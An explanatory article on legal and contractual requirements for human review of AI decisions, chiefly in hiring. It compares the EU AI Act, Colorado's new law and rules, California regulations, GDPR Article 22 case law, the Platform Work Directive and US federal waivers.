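# Human-in-the-loop requirements for AI: what they demand of staff and why they are hard to switch off

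## What a human-in-the-loop requirement is

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a rule that a person must review an AI system's decision or action before it can take effect or become final. Legislators write these rules into statutes, AI suppliers put them in their terms of use, and software companies build them into products as an approval step. They apply mostly where a mistake would hurt a particular person, as in hiring, credit, insurance, medical treatment or public benefits.

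*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of an employer with more applicants than its recruiters can review. Applicants record video answers to interview questions. One program transcribes the answers, and another, trained on data from 1,000 earlier applicants, scores each person's fit from 0 to 100 percent. A hiring manager uses the scores to choose whom to invite. The known weakness is that poor audio garbles the transcript, especially when English is not the applicant's first language, and this can lower the score for reasons unrelated to the job.

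The employer could require a person at any of three points. It could hold every rejection until the manager has reviewed the application and confirmed the decision. It could let the software send invitations and rejections automatically while somebody monitors the transcription error rates and stops the run if they rise. Or it could have a person review a decision only when an applicant complains. If the manager must confirm rejections, they may catch a low score caused by a bad microphone before the applicant ever learns of it. If review comes only after a complaint, the applicant has already lost the interview slot and must suspect a mistake before anyone checks.

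### In the loop, on the loop, after the fact

These arrangements are usually called "human in the loop", "human on the loop" and review after the fact, but people use the terms loosely. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) point out that "human in the loop" can refer to two very different roles: an annotator who labels training examples for a learning system, or a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose replacing the loop metaphor with the causal question of whether the decision would have been made without the person.

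A person is in the loop if no decision takes effect until they contribute something, even if that is only a signature. Baum and Laux call this position a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and they can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux call this position a switch.

The two can be neighbouring settings in the same program. On the scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. The scale presents this as one more step in machine authority, but Baum and Laux think it is a change in kind. For example, if the hiring manager goes to lunch, the level 5 system sends no rejections, while the level 6 system sends all of them.

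Being on the loop also comes in several versions, which differ in when the person can act:

- In the *synchronous* version the person can step in before an individual decision takes effect. Someone watching a live dashboard is in this position. So is someone who can pull decisions out of a batch before the system releases it the next morning, since the length of the delay makes no difference.
- In the *asynchronous* version the person reads logs or audits results every so often and corrects how the system behaves from then on. The decisions in the log have already taken effect.
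- In the *anticipatory* version the person sets limits beforehand, such as the score below which the software rejects an applicant, and revises them after seeing how they work out.

Review after the fact means reviewing a decision that has already taken effect. An audit of last month's rejections is plainly asynchronous. A complaint is harder to classify, because the reviewer can still reverse that particular rejection, whereas Baum and Laux describe asynchronous correction as shaping later decisions. This arrangement is common enough to need its own name. Online platforms in the EU, for instance, may moderate content by algorithm but must involve "appropriately qualified staff" when users complain (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

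Whether somebody is in the loop also depends on the decision. The hiring manager in the example is in the loop for invitations, because nobody gets one unless the manager picks them, but not for the scores, which the software produces alone. So if the manager opens only the top twenty files, the employer can truthfully say that a human chooses every candidate, although no human has assessed most of the interviews.

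### Being present and being able to change the outcome

A person in the loop may still lack the time to look, the knowledge to spot a mistake, or the courage to act on it. By Baum and Laux's definition, someone who must click "approve" on every decision is in the loop even if they do so without thinking, but they are not an overseer. An overseer is systematically prepared to monitor the system and in a position to intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks it creates. A well-prepared person who can switch the system off may protect applicants better than a bored one who must approve every decision.

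Poland's job centres are a clear example of the gap between human supervision on paper and in practice, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Between 2014 and 2019 the centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person got. Client advisers supervised the algorithm and had the authority to override it, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. The system also presented its results in a way that made them hard to check against the person's circumstances. In some offices, local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher up.

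*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes the workflow at Jobindex, a recruiting service. Its recruiters analyse the job advertisement, assess the candidates the algorithm recommends, add others through their own manual searches, and have final responsibility for whom the service contacts. Although this doesn't prove that they choose well, their own searches give them something to compare the algorithm's list with, which the Polish advisers mostly lacked.

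Four conditions for effective oversight separate the two cases. Sterz and colleagues set them out in 2024, and the EDPS briefing builds on their work. The system must offer a way to intervene. The person overseeing it must have the information needed to evaluate its decisions, have real freedom to override them, and want to reduce harm to the people affected, which is the purpose of the role. The Polish advisers had the formal means to intervene but too little information and freedom. "Meaningful human review", a phrase common in laws and contracts, means roughly the same thing, which is review by someone with the time, information, competence and authority to change the outcome.

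European regulators already give legal weight to whether a person has real influence over a decision. EU guidelines from 2018, which Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) quotes in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, warn organisations against "fabricating" human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatic profiles to people and has no actual influence on the result, the guidelines still class the decision as solely automated.

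### Who sets the requirement and who carries it out

Almost every arrangement involves three roles. The *provider* is the organisation that builds an AI system or puts it on the market. The *deployer* uses the system in its own work and employs the *reviewers*, who check, approve, change or stop the system's output.

A lawsuit in California shows how much can depend on telling these roles apart. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells personnel software, in 2023, after he was, by his account, rejected 80 to 100 times through its system. He alleges that its screening discriminated against him as a Black man over 40 with disabilities. Workday denies it. "Our customers maintain full control of their hiring process," a spokesperson told the trade site ITPro, whose article *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reported the ruling that let the case go ahead. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block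 AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises court filings of November 2026 in which the company adds that each customer switches on and configures the disputed features, and that Workday itself "made none of the decisions". The plaintiffs argue that the tools apply common screening logic across employers, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris.

Workday's defence is that the deployer and its reviewers make the decision. How convincing that is depends on what the recruiters did with the rankings. Nobody can determine that from the software, and it probably varies between employers. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, treats a nominal human in the loop as weak evidence of anything unless that person has the time, authority and information to correct the system.

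Several people can share the reviewer's role. In their hiring example, Gaube and colleagues split it among three. The hiring manager looks at individual applicants and can ignore a score. A technician watches error rates and fairness measures across whole groups and can stop the scoring program. A compliance officer judges whether the problems the others report amount to unfair treatment, and can also stop the program. The split is sensible because a manager who sees one odd score cannot know that similar scores keep going to people who learned English as adults.

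A human-in-the-loop requirement can come from four sources, the most obvious of which is law. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and Colorado passed new rules for automated decisions in May 2026. These rules bind the employer regardless of what its software can do.

A supplier's terms are the next source, and they are easy to overlook. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires meaningful review of a high-risk recommendation from one of its Claude models before anyone uses it to implement a decision. The reviewer must be qualified and have authority to change the recommendation. Anthropic's list of high-risk uses includes screening, ranking, advancing and rejecting job candidates. The policy also covers end users of other companies' products that run on Claude, so it can apply to an employer that bought its hiring software from another company. OpenAI's *Usage policies*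 (2026), in force since 20 November, bar the automation of high-stakes actions in employment and other sensitive areas "without human review". This wording is looser because it doesn't specify what the reviewer has to know or whether the reviewer must be able to change anything.

A provider can also build the requirement into the program, so that a rejection stays in a queue until a recruiter releases it. AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, often have an *approval prompt*, a request for a person's permission before an action such as deleting a file.

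Finally, the deployer's own policy assigns the general duty to specific staff. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, shows what such a policy might include. The organisation documents who supervises what, puts the power to override into the written task description, and gives operators a right to halt the whole system, without reprisal, if they suspect a systemic fault. For decisions with legal effects, more than one person checks independently, and a set procedure settles disagreements. If the Polish job centres had adopted and followed a policy like this, local managers could hardly have forbidden overrides.

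One rejected application can fall under all four sources at once, and they need not agree on what the reviewer should do.

### Two ways a requirement resists configuration

An administrator can turn most features of business software on or off, but a requirement for human review is hard to turn on or off in two distinct senses.

Human review can be hard to switch off in the sense that the organisation running the system may have no right to do so. Suppose a hiring program has an option to send rejections automatically. If the program runs on an OpenAI model, an employer that turns this option on and reviews nothing breaks OpenAI's terms, and may also break the law, depending on where it is. Changing the setting doesn't remove the duty to review, which comes from a contract or a statute. Some duties are also *non-waivable*, meaning that neither the deployer nor the person affected can give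 them up by choice or contract.

In the other sense, turning on a review step may not meet the requirement. A program can hold back a rejection until somebody clicks, but it can't make that person read the application. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate "however routine", so the software can guarantee that a reviewer has a place in the process, but little else. The EDPS checklist suggests ways to keep reviewers attentive: a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during review, deliberate errors that the organisation plants to see whether operators notice, and periodic tests of how well operators decide without the system. All of these take staff time.

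An employer can have a human review step switched on and still break a rule that requires meaningful review. For example, if its recruiters confirm 600 rejections in one morning, every log entry will carry a human name, but the review may not count as meaningful.

Reviewers can click without paying attention partly because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of an alarm, when other evidence shows that the machine is wrong. This bias leads to errors of commission, when a person follows a mistaken instruction, and errors of omission, when a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

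The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. Airlines and safety agencies had increasingly automated the cockpit, largely because so many accidents were traced to human error. In the 1990s, researchers working with NASA's Ames Research Center suspected that the new aids were also causing errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) used the term "automation bias" in its subtitle, and the group went on to study the bias in pilots who fly with computerised displays. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka wrote that decision aids might create different opportunities for human error rather than remove it.

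In hiring, an error of omission occurs when nobody opens a good application because the software ranked it 400th. An error of commission occurs when a recruiter confirms a rejection even though the CV on the screen meets the requirement. ITPro reports that Jill Hughes, another plaintiff against Workday, says some of her rejections cited a minimum requirement that she did meet. The case may show whether a recruiter ever looked at those applications.

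## What the law asks of reviewers

If nobody at the employer opened Jill Hughes's applications, the employer may have broken the law, depending on where she applied. Some laws require only that a recruiter could have stepped in, some require a person to make the decision, and some let a rejected applicant ask for a person to look again. A staffing manager needs to know which kind applies, because each requires different people at a different point in the process.

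### The AI Act: five abilities, and staff to use them

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, which are listed in Annex III and include software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs, and Article 26 requires the deployer to find people to do this.

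Neither article applies yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts, now start on 2 August 2028.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the official text as it stood in July 2026. Paragraph 4 lists five things that the people overseeing a system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". For the hiring manager with the video interviews, they come to roughly this:

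- The manager can understand what the system does well and badly, and can monitor it closely enough to notice faults. That means knowing that poor audio garbles the transcripts, and having some way to see when it has happened.
- The manager can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias by name.
- The manager can interpret the output correctly. A fit of 62 percent is not much use to somebody who doesn't know whether it predicts good work or just measures resemblance to earlier applicants.
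- The manager can decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or can disregard, override or reverse its output.
- The manager can intervene while the system is running, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

It is odd to require a provider to keep reviewers aware of automation bias. The provider can put a warning on the screen, or show the interview before the score, but it can't control whether the manager is still alert at the end of the week.

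Some of the oversight work passes to the employer, as the deployer of the system. A provider may build oversight measures into the product or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, and the deployer has to use the system according to the provider's instructions. If those instructions require a person to listen to every interview with bad audio, the provider has in effect set a staffing requirement for all its customers, though each customer can still decide how to organise its own people to meet it.

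Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer's main duty towards its reviewers is to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Polish client advisers would not have met most of these requirements, because they were undertrained and, in some offices, forbidden to override.

The sentence doesn't mention time, and neither article sets a maximum caseload or a minimum number of reviewers, so "support" probably has to cover these. A reviewer who has to confirm 600 rejections in a morning hardly seems to have the support they need, but a manager can't tell from the Act whether 60 would be acceptable.

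Article 26 also requires the deployer to monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and stop using the system. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and must tell applicants that one is helping to decide about them. The reviewer is the most likely person to notice a fault, and may well be junior. Unless reviewers know whom to call, and that person can suspend the system, the employer could unintentionally breach its duty to stop using it.

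Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision. The five abilities are powers to step in. They describe what Baum and Laux call a switch, a position from which somebody can stop or change what the system does by default. An employer could let the software send rejections automatically and still comply if its oversight measures fit the risks. This condition matters in hiring.

The Act does require a gate in one case, remote biometric identification, such as matching the faces in a station against a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Both need the necessary competence, training and authority, so a security firm that runs such a system at night needs two qualified people at night. Under recital 73, which explains the provision, the two may come from different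 organisations, one of them may be the operator, and an automatic log entry can be enough to record their checks. The word "separately" suggests that the second person should not simply endorse the first one's answer, although the article doesn't specify whether they may see it. National or EU law can lift the two-person rule for police, border and asylum authorities where the rule is considered disproportionate.

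### Colorado: a score counts once the manager has seen it

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027, eleven months before the AI Act's duties for hiring software, and its rules for human reviewers are much more detailed. It replaced a 2024 AI law that never took effect. The new law covers *automated decision-making technology*, which is roughly software that processes personal data and computes an output that somebody uses to make, guide or assist a decision about a person.

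The duties apply if a tool's output "materially influences" a decision about, for example, a job, a loan, a home or medical care, even if the tool doesn't make the decision by itself (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

Rules that the Colorado Department of Law adopted on 19 November 2026 make it hard for an employer to argue that the recruiter made the decision and the score was merely on the screen. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter article for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. Under Rule 6.2, the state presumes that a tool materially influenced a decision if it produced a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer reviewed that output "before or during the decision-making process". The employer must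 then show that the output did not materially influence the decision.

The employer can rebut the presumption, but only with evidence about the person who decided. The rules list what would help:

- The person independently reviewed or analysed "substantial information" other than the tool's output.
- They had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- They had the authority to conduct their own review.
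- They had the expertise in the subject to do it.
- The employer made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

Staney also quotes the law firm Fisher Phillips, which puts it more bluntly: "Saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal."

#### The hiring example in the rules

Rule 6.3, which Staney also quotes, gives the example of a hiring manager who reviews work samples and interviews every candidate in person, but also checks how the AI tool scored them. Even after this careful a review, the presumption applies because the manager saw the score while deciding. The manager can probably rebut it "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review". If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer has nothing to rebut the presumption with.

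So the careful manager also has to keep a written record, because doing all the work without one leaves a manager legally not much better off than doing none. Dated interview notes would presumably be enough, as would comments on the samples that add detail beyond the score.

Every candidate in the example gets an interview, which is not how most vacancies work. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) describes a more ordinary case. An employer gets several hundred applications, a tool ranks them, and the manager mostly interviews the people at the top. The employer may have good evidence of an independent review for those people, but it has none for the applicant ranked 300th, because nobody read that application. Applicants near the bottom are also the most likely to ask what happened.

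Hiding the scores from the manager wouldn't solve this. According to the same law firm, the adopted rules also treat a tool as possibly influencing a decision if staff use its output to filter, organise or narrow the information that the decision-maker considers. However, the Colorado General Assembly's text of the statute excludes a tool that an individual uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review, so both the rules and the exclusion mention organising information. The likeliest way to reconcile them is that the law excludes software that sorts applications by date or puts them in one format, but covers software that sorts them by how good the applicant looks. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) interprets the exclusions in much this way and concludes that most tools that evaluate a person will be covered.

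The same firm stresses that Colorado has no general exception for decisions that a human reviews. This leaves a case that the rules' example doesn't quite settle. Suppose the careful manager can't choose between two finalists after the interviews and picks the one with the higher score. The manager had time, expertise, authority and plenty of other information, but the score still determined the choice. Evidence of an independent review shows that the manager could decide without the score, but not that the manager did. Under the statute's definition, the tool probably influenced that decision.

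Counting a manager's disagreement with the tool as evidence also creates a slightly perverse incentive. Disagreement makes sense as a sign that managers feel free to disagree, but an employer that wants such evidence on file could get it by encouraging them to overrule correct scores.

#### Why the version matters

Many law firms published summaries while the text was still changing. According to National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus*, the presumption in the interim draft of 6 October applied if a decision-maker saw the output *and the decision matched it*. The adopted wording that Staney quotes doesn't include the second condition. An employer can now offer a mismatch as evidence, but an employer that overruled the tool may still start out under a presumption that would not have applied under the October draft.

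In the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, Rule 6 covered the notice that an employer sends after a rejection. The numbering has also changed since then, so a compliance policy that cites "Rule 6" from August now refers to the wrong subject.

If an employer loses the argument about influence, the tool is covered, and the employer owes applicants notices, corrections of wrong data and, if they ask, a second look. Losing doesn't mean that the employer discriminated against anyone.

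### The second look after a rejection

The manager in the hiring example makes the original decision. Colorado's law also provides for a separate reviewer if a rejected applicant requests "meaningful human review". According to the business magazine ColoradoBiz, the statute itself requires this reviewer to have training for the task and authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must also consider the relevant available evidence and not simply default to the tool's output.

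The adopted rules add that AI "may not assist" in this review. The original manager could look at the score, but the reviewer cannot, and the wording is broad enough to cover more than scores. In the video interview example, a strict reading would require the reviewer to watch the recording instead of reading the machine's transcript. That takes longer, but in this case it keeps the reviewer from relying on the transcript, which contains the known fault.

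Independence from the first decision also matters, since a manager reviewing their own rejection has an obvious reason to confirm it. Seyfarth, a law firm, reported that under the August draft the reviewer should, where feasible, be neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate. In a large company this means finding a trained colleague in another team. The words "where feasible" allow for firms where the owner does the hiring and everyone else is a subordinate, and the October draft also allowed reviewers from outside the organisation. An employer should check these details against the adopted text before planning a rota around them.

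The October draft included the example of a staffing company whose AI tool produces a shortlist. An employer that hires from the list can pay the staffing company to help with compliance, but the employer remains responsible for it.

Reviewers also need to know how the tool reached its result, and the provider, which Colorado calls the developer, holds much of that knowledge. The statute requires developers to give deployers instructions for use, monitoring and, where applicable, human review. The August draft specified that these instructions should cover, as appropriate, how to identify the main factors behind a particular output. Without this information, a reviewer can form their own opinion of an applicant but can't tell what went wrong the first time.

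According to Staney, if a covered tool influenced a rejection, the employer has 30 days after the rejection to send the applicant a disclosure that explains the tool's role. It has 15 days to answer a request for more information. If the applicant asks for human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and complete the review within 45.

If an employer rejects an applicant on 4 January 2027, the disclosure is due by 3 February. If she asks for a review on 10 February, and both periods run from that day, the employer must confirm by 20 February and finish by 27 March. By then somebody else may have been doing the job for two months. The reviewer can still formally change the decision, but how much that helps the applicant depends on whether there is another vacancy. Employers therefore have a good reason to put their effort into the first decision.

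These requests are hard to staff because they arrive unevenly. A big recruitment round produces hundreds of disclosures at about the same time, and the requests will follow in a bunch, each with its own 45-day period. Reviewers need training beforehand, can't use the software that made the first round manageable, and perhaps can't come from the team that knows the vacancy best. The duty applies only as far as review is commercially reasonable, and according to National Law Review, a legal news site, a company that declines on that ground must support its decision with specific evidence.

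Deployers must keep compliance records for at least three years, according to a National Law Review summary of the statute, while the AI Act's minimum for logs is six months. The three-year period suits the presumption, because a manager who has to show how they chose between candidates two years ago will need records of that decision.

### Whether Colorado can enforce its rules

Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, can't enforce the law for now. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, is challenging the law in federal court in *xAI v. Weiser*, and a court order bars Weiser from enforcing it until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion to block it. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days after the rules are adopted to file that motion. Counted from 19 November, the deadline is 17 December. Moore & Van Allen add that xAI might not file.

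The rules have been adopted but are not yet final. The attorney general still has to issue a formal opinion on them. The department then files the rules and the opinion with the secretary of state, and the rules become final 20 days after publication.

Even without the lawsuit, an employer wouldn't face penalties straight away. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a rejected applicant can't sue under it. Through 2030, the attorney general must generally give a business notice of an alleged violation and 60 days to fix it. That period works well for correcting a missing notice, but it helps much less if managers kept no record of how they decided, because the employer can't retroactively give recruiters more time for those decisions. Enforcement is on hold, but the law still takes effect on 1 January.

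### California: enough human involvement takes the tool out of scope

California's new privacy regulations on automated decisions must be followed from the same day as Colorado's law, but their test is what the person did, whereas Colorado's is how the output affected the decision.

The regulations cover a tool only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

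The careful manager in the Colorado example would therefore meet California's test much more easily. They interview everyone, read the samples, know what the score means and are free to ignore it, so the employer doesn't owe applicants the notices and choices required for a covered tool. This would be true even if the score broke a tie between two finalists, because California's test doesn't consider how much the output influenced the result. A manager who simply hires the top-ranked applicant would fail the test in both states.

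In California, an employer gains a lot from having a competent person review the decision, since that can remove the other duties. In Colorado, such a reviewer helps, but the employer also needs proof, and the safest course is to give the score less weight. California's test, unlike Colorado's rules, has no separate item for time, so an employer could conclude that a trained recruiter with full authority and ninety seconds per file satisfies it. The word "analyse" ought to rule that out.

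The California regulations apply only to businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy act. A business is covered if it has more than about $28 million in annual revenue, processes the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns over half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado's law has no such thresholds and also applies to nonprofits.

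If a tool does fall within California's rules, the person affected can generally opt out of it. A business can avoid offering the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who has authority to overturn the result, as National Law Review's *Deadline Approaches for Complying With California Rules on Automated Decision-making Technology* explains. An employer can therefore have staff review every applicant before the decision, which takes the tool out of scope, or review only the applicants who appeal afterward.

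### GDPR: when a person's part is too small to count

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Whether the article applies therefore depends on how much a human is involved in the decision. Companies can still make solely automated decisions of this kind if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When relying on a contract or consent, the company must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

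Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company can argue that it doesn't apply if one employee glances at each file. European courts have become less willing to accept this argument, for reasons given in two judgments from 2023.

The EU's Court of Justice decided the first case in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the score to banks. A bank refused someone a loan because of a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA gave only general information, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

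The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said a poor score almost always led to refusal. The judges worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score and the bank couldn't, since it hadn't calculated it.

Like SCHUFA, Workday argues that its customers make the decisions, though it does so in an American court under quite different law. In the EU, that argument now depends on how the customers' reviewers use the ranking. If they follow it almost every time, its provider may be the one making the decision. The EU court gave no percentage for "strongly". A low override rate is a warning sign but doesn't prove much alone, since reviewers would also rarely disagree with a score that was nearly always right.

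Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts because its systems had flagged possible fraud. It argued that the decisions weren't solely automated because members of its own specialist risk team had looked at the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber hadn't shown real human involvement and called the staff's part little more than symbolic. Uber therefore had to explain to the drivers how the automated decisions worked.

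The ruling matters for a staffing manager because Uber had a team to review these cases, and that wasn't enough to settle the question in its favour. Once a driver disputes the review, the company must be able to show what its reviewers looked at and what they could have done about it. Colorado has now written a similar burden into a rule, which also lists what employers have to prove.

Under the 2018 EU data protection guidelines that warn against fabricated human involvement, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an affected person asks for human intervention, the company has one month to respond under the GDPR, and can extend this by two more months for complex or numerous requests.

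### Platform work: protecting the person who overrides

Drivers like those who sued Uber can now rely on a more specific law, the EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024. It covers companies that organise work through an app, such as ride-hailing and food delivery companies. It also addresses what happens to reviewers who disagree with the machine's decisions more often than the company would like, which the other laws mostly don't cover.

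The directive requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee and evaluate the decisions that their automated systems make or support. These staff need the competence, training and authority to do so, including the authority to override automated decisions. They must also have protection from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this work. The Polish advisers whose managers discouraged overrides had no such protection. The "necessary authority" required by the AI Act might include it, but a reviewer who lost their job over an override would have to argue that it does.

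The directive's phrase "enough staff" is also more useful to a manager than it looks, because it applies to the whole operation. The AI Act and the GDPR attach their requirements to individuals, so a company could satisfy them on paper with one excellent reviewer who has far too much work. The directive gives no ratio of reviewers to workers, though, and the platform makes the first estimate itself.

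The directive requires a human to make the most serious decisions, which are those that restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or do equivalent harm. A platform can't let software deactivate a driver at midnight and have somebody confirm it in the morning, so if it wants to suspend accounts at night, it needs staff on duty to make those decisions.

It is less clear from the wording alone whether a quick click would count as a human decision, but a platform would be unwise to rely on one after the Uber ruling. The directive also requires the platform to give the worker written reasons for a suspension or termination, no later than the day it takes effect, and a contact person to discuss it with. These duties make a cursory decision harder to defend, and they give whoever must explain it to the driver a reason to understand it first.

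A worker can then ask the platform to review the decision, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. Colorado allows 45 days, but a shorter deadline makes sense here because a driver without an account has no income while waiting. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

Platforms must also evaluate how their automated decisions affect the people who work for them at least every two years, and must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination at work, the platform must take the necessary steps, which can include changing the system or stopping its use.

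EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. This step matters more than for the AI Act or the GDPR, which apply directly. In a country that has missed the deadline, a driver, or a reviewer punished for an override, generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. A platform that works in several countries therefore has to check each country's law, including what its reviewers can claim.

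### The duties by law

| Duty | EU AI Act | Colorado | California | GDPR, Article 22 | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Necessary competence and training | Subject expertise to rebut the presumption; training for review on request | Must know how to interpret and use the output | Competence to change the decision, under the 2018 guidelines | Necessary competence and training |
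| Time | Not stated; "necessary support" may cover it | Time reasonably necessary, to rebut the presumption | Not stated in the test | Not stated | Enough staff for effective oversight |
| Information | The system's capacities and limits; means to interpret its output | Substantial information besides the output; relevant available evidence for review on request | The output and any other relevant information | All relevant data, under the guidelines | Enough to give the worker written reasons |
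| Authority | To disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system | To conduct an independent review; on request, to approve, modify or override | To make or change the decision | To change the decision, under the guidelines | To override automated decisions |
| Independence | Two separate checks for remote biometric identification | No AI assistance in review on request; the August draft also called for a different, non-subordinate reviewer where feasible | Not stated in the test | Not stated | Protection from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment |
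| Records | Logs for at least six months | Compliance records for at least three years | Not part of the test | Company must be able to show that it complies | Evaluation at least every two years |
| Deadlines | None for reviewing a decision | 10 days to confirm a review request, 45 to complete it | Not part of the test | One month to respond to a request, with a possible two-month extension | Two weeks to answer a request for review |

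## Which requirements can be relaxed, and by whom

Whether an employer can get out of a duty, and whom it has to ask, depends mostly on where the duty comes from. Legislatures can amend statutes, and suppliers can rewrite their terms. Administrators can change a program's settings, but not the duties behind them.

### Duties that nobody involved can give up

A legislature can repeal any legal duty it created, but the parties to a decision can't drop a non-waivable requirement, even if they all want to.

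The GDPR lets people waive part of the requirement for human review. If loan applicants explicitly consent, a lender can leave the decisions entirely to software, but the consent form can't remove the applicants' right to human intervention afterwards. The lender can therefore move its reviewers from before the decision to after it, and will probably need fewer of them because only some applicants will complain.

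The Platform Work Directive goes further by requiring a human to decide suspensions and terminations, even if the worker consents to automation. A driver can't, for example, agree to automatic suspensions in return for a lower commission.

### What legislatures have relaxed

The AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match. Police, border, migration and asylum authorities can be exempt, but other users of the same software, such as stadium operators, cannot. Under the European Commission's text of Article 14, the exemption applies only if EU or national law treats the rule as disproportionate in these areas, so a police chief who is short of staff can't grant it.

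Suppose a country passes such a law for small border posts where one officer works at night. The exemption lifts the whole requirement and does not replace it with a one-person check. The general duty in Article 14 still applies, so a competent person must be able to disregard the match or stop the system. In Baum and Laux's terms, the post goes from a two-person gate to a switch, unless the country's own law adds a check. Other provisions of the Act still prevent police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects solely because of a match.

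Legislatures can also relax a duty by delaying it. The Digital Omnibus gave employers 16 more months before the AI Act's duties for hiring software apply. An employer that had trained reviewers for August 2026 could put them on other work until December 2027, unless it needed them to comply with the GDPR, which applies throughout.

### Officials who can waive a duty or decline to enforce it

In the US government, a senior official can waive human oversight for a single system. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for federal agencies' "high-impact" AI, including human oversight suited to the use. High-impact AI is roughly AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

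An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system. The officer must first assess the system's risks in its context, then determine in writing that following the practice would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or unacceptably impede critical agency operations. The agency must track its waivers and report them to the budget office, and the officer can revoke them. An earlier memorandum from the Biden administration gave chief AI officers much the same power.

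Suppose software sorts applications for emergency aid after a hurricane, and a caseworker has to confirm each result. If the caseworkers are ten days behind, the officer could argue that the delay is more dangerous than the occasional wrong result. The other ground, an impediment to operations, is easier to apply too broadly, because almost any staff shortage impedes some operation. The officer also works for the agency that wants the waiver and is responsible for promoting its use of AI, so preventing unjustified waivers depends largely on whether anyone outside the agency reads the reports.

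Colorado's attorney general has relaxed the state's new law less formally, by indicating how he would enforce it. According to the cover letter to the October draft of the rules, enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses came into compliance. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this doesn't bind future enforcement decisions or define "egregious". The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after the final rules before any obligation applied, or a grace period. Failing that, it wanted the obligations phased in, starting with those of highest impact, such as meaningful human review.

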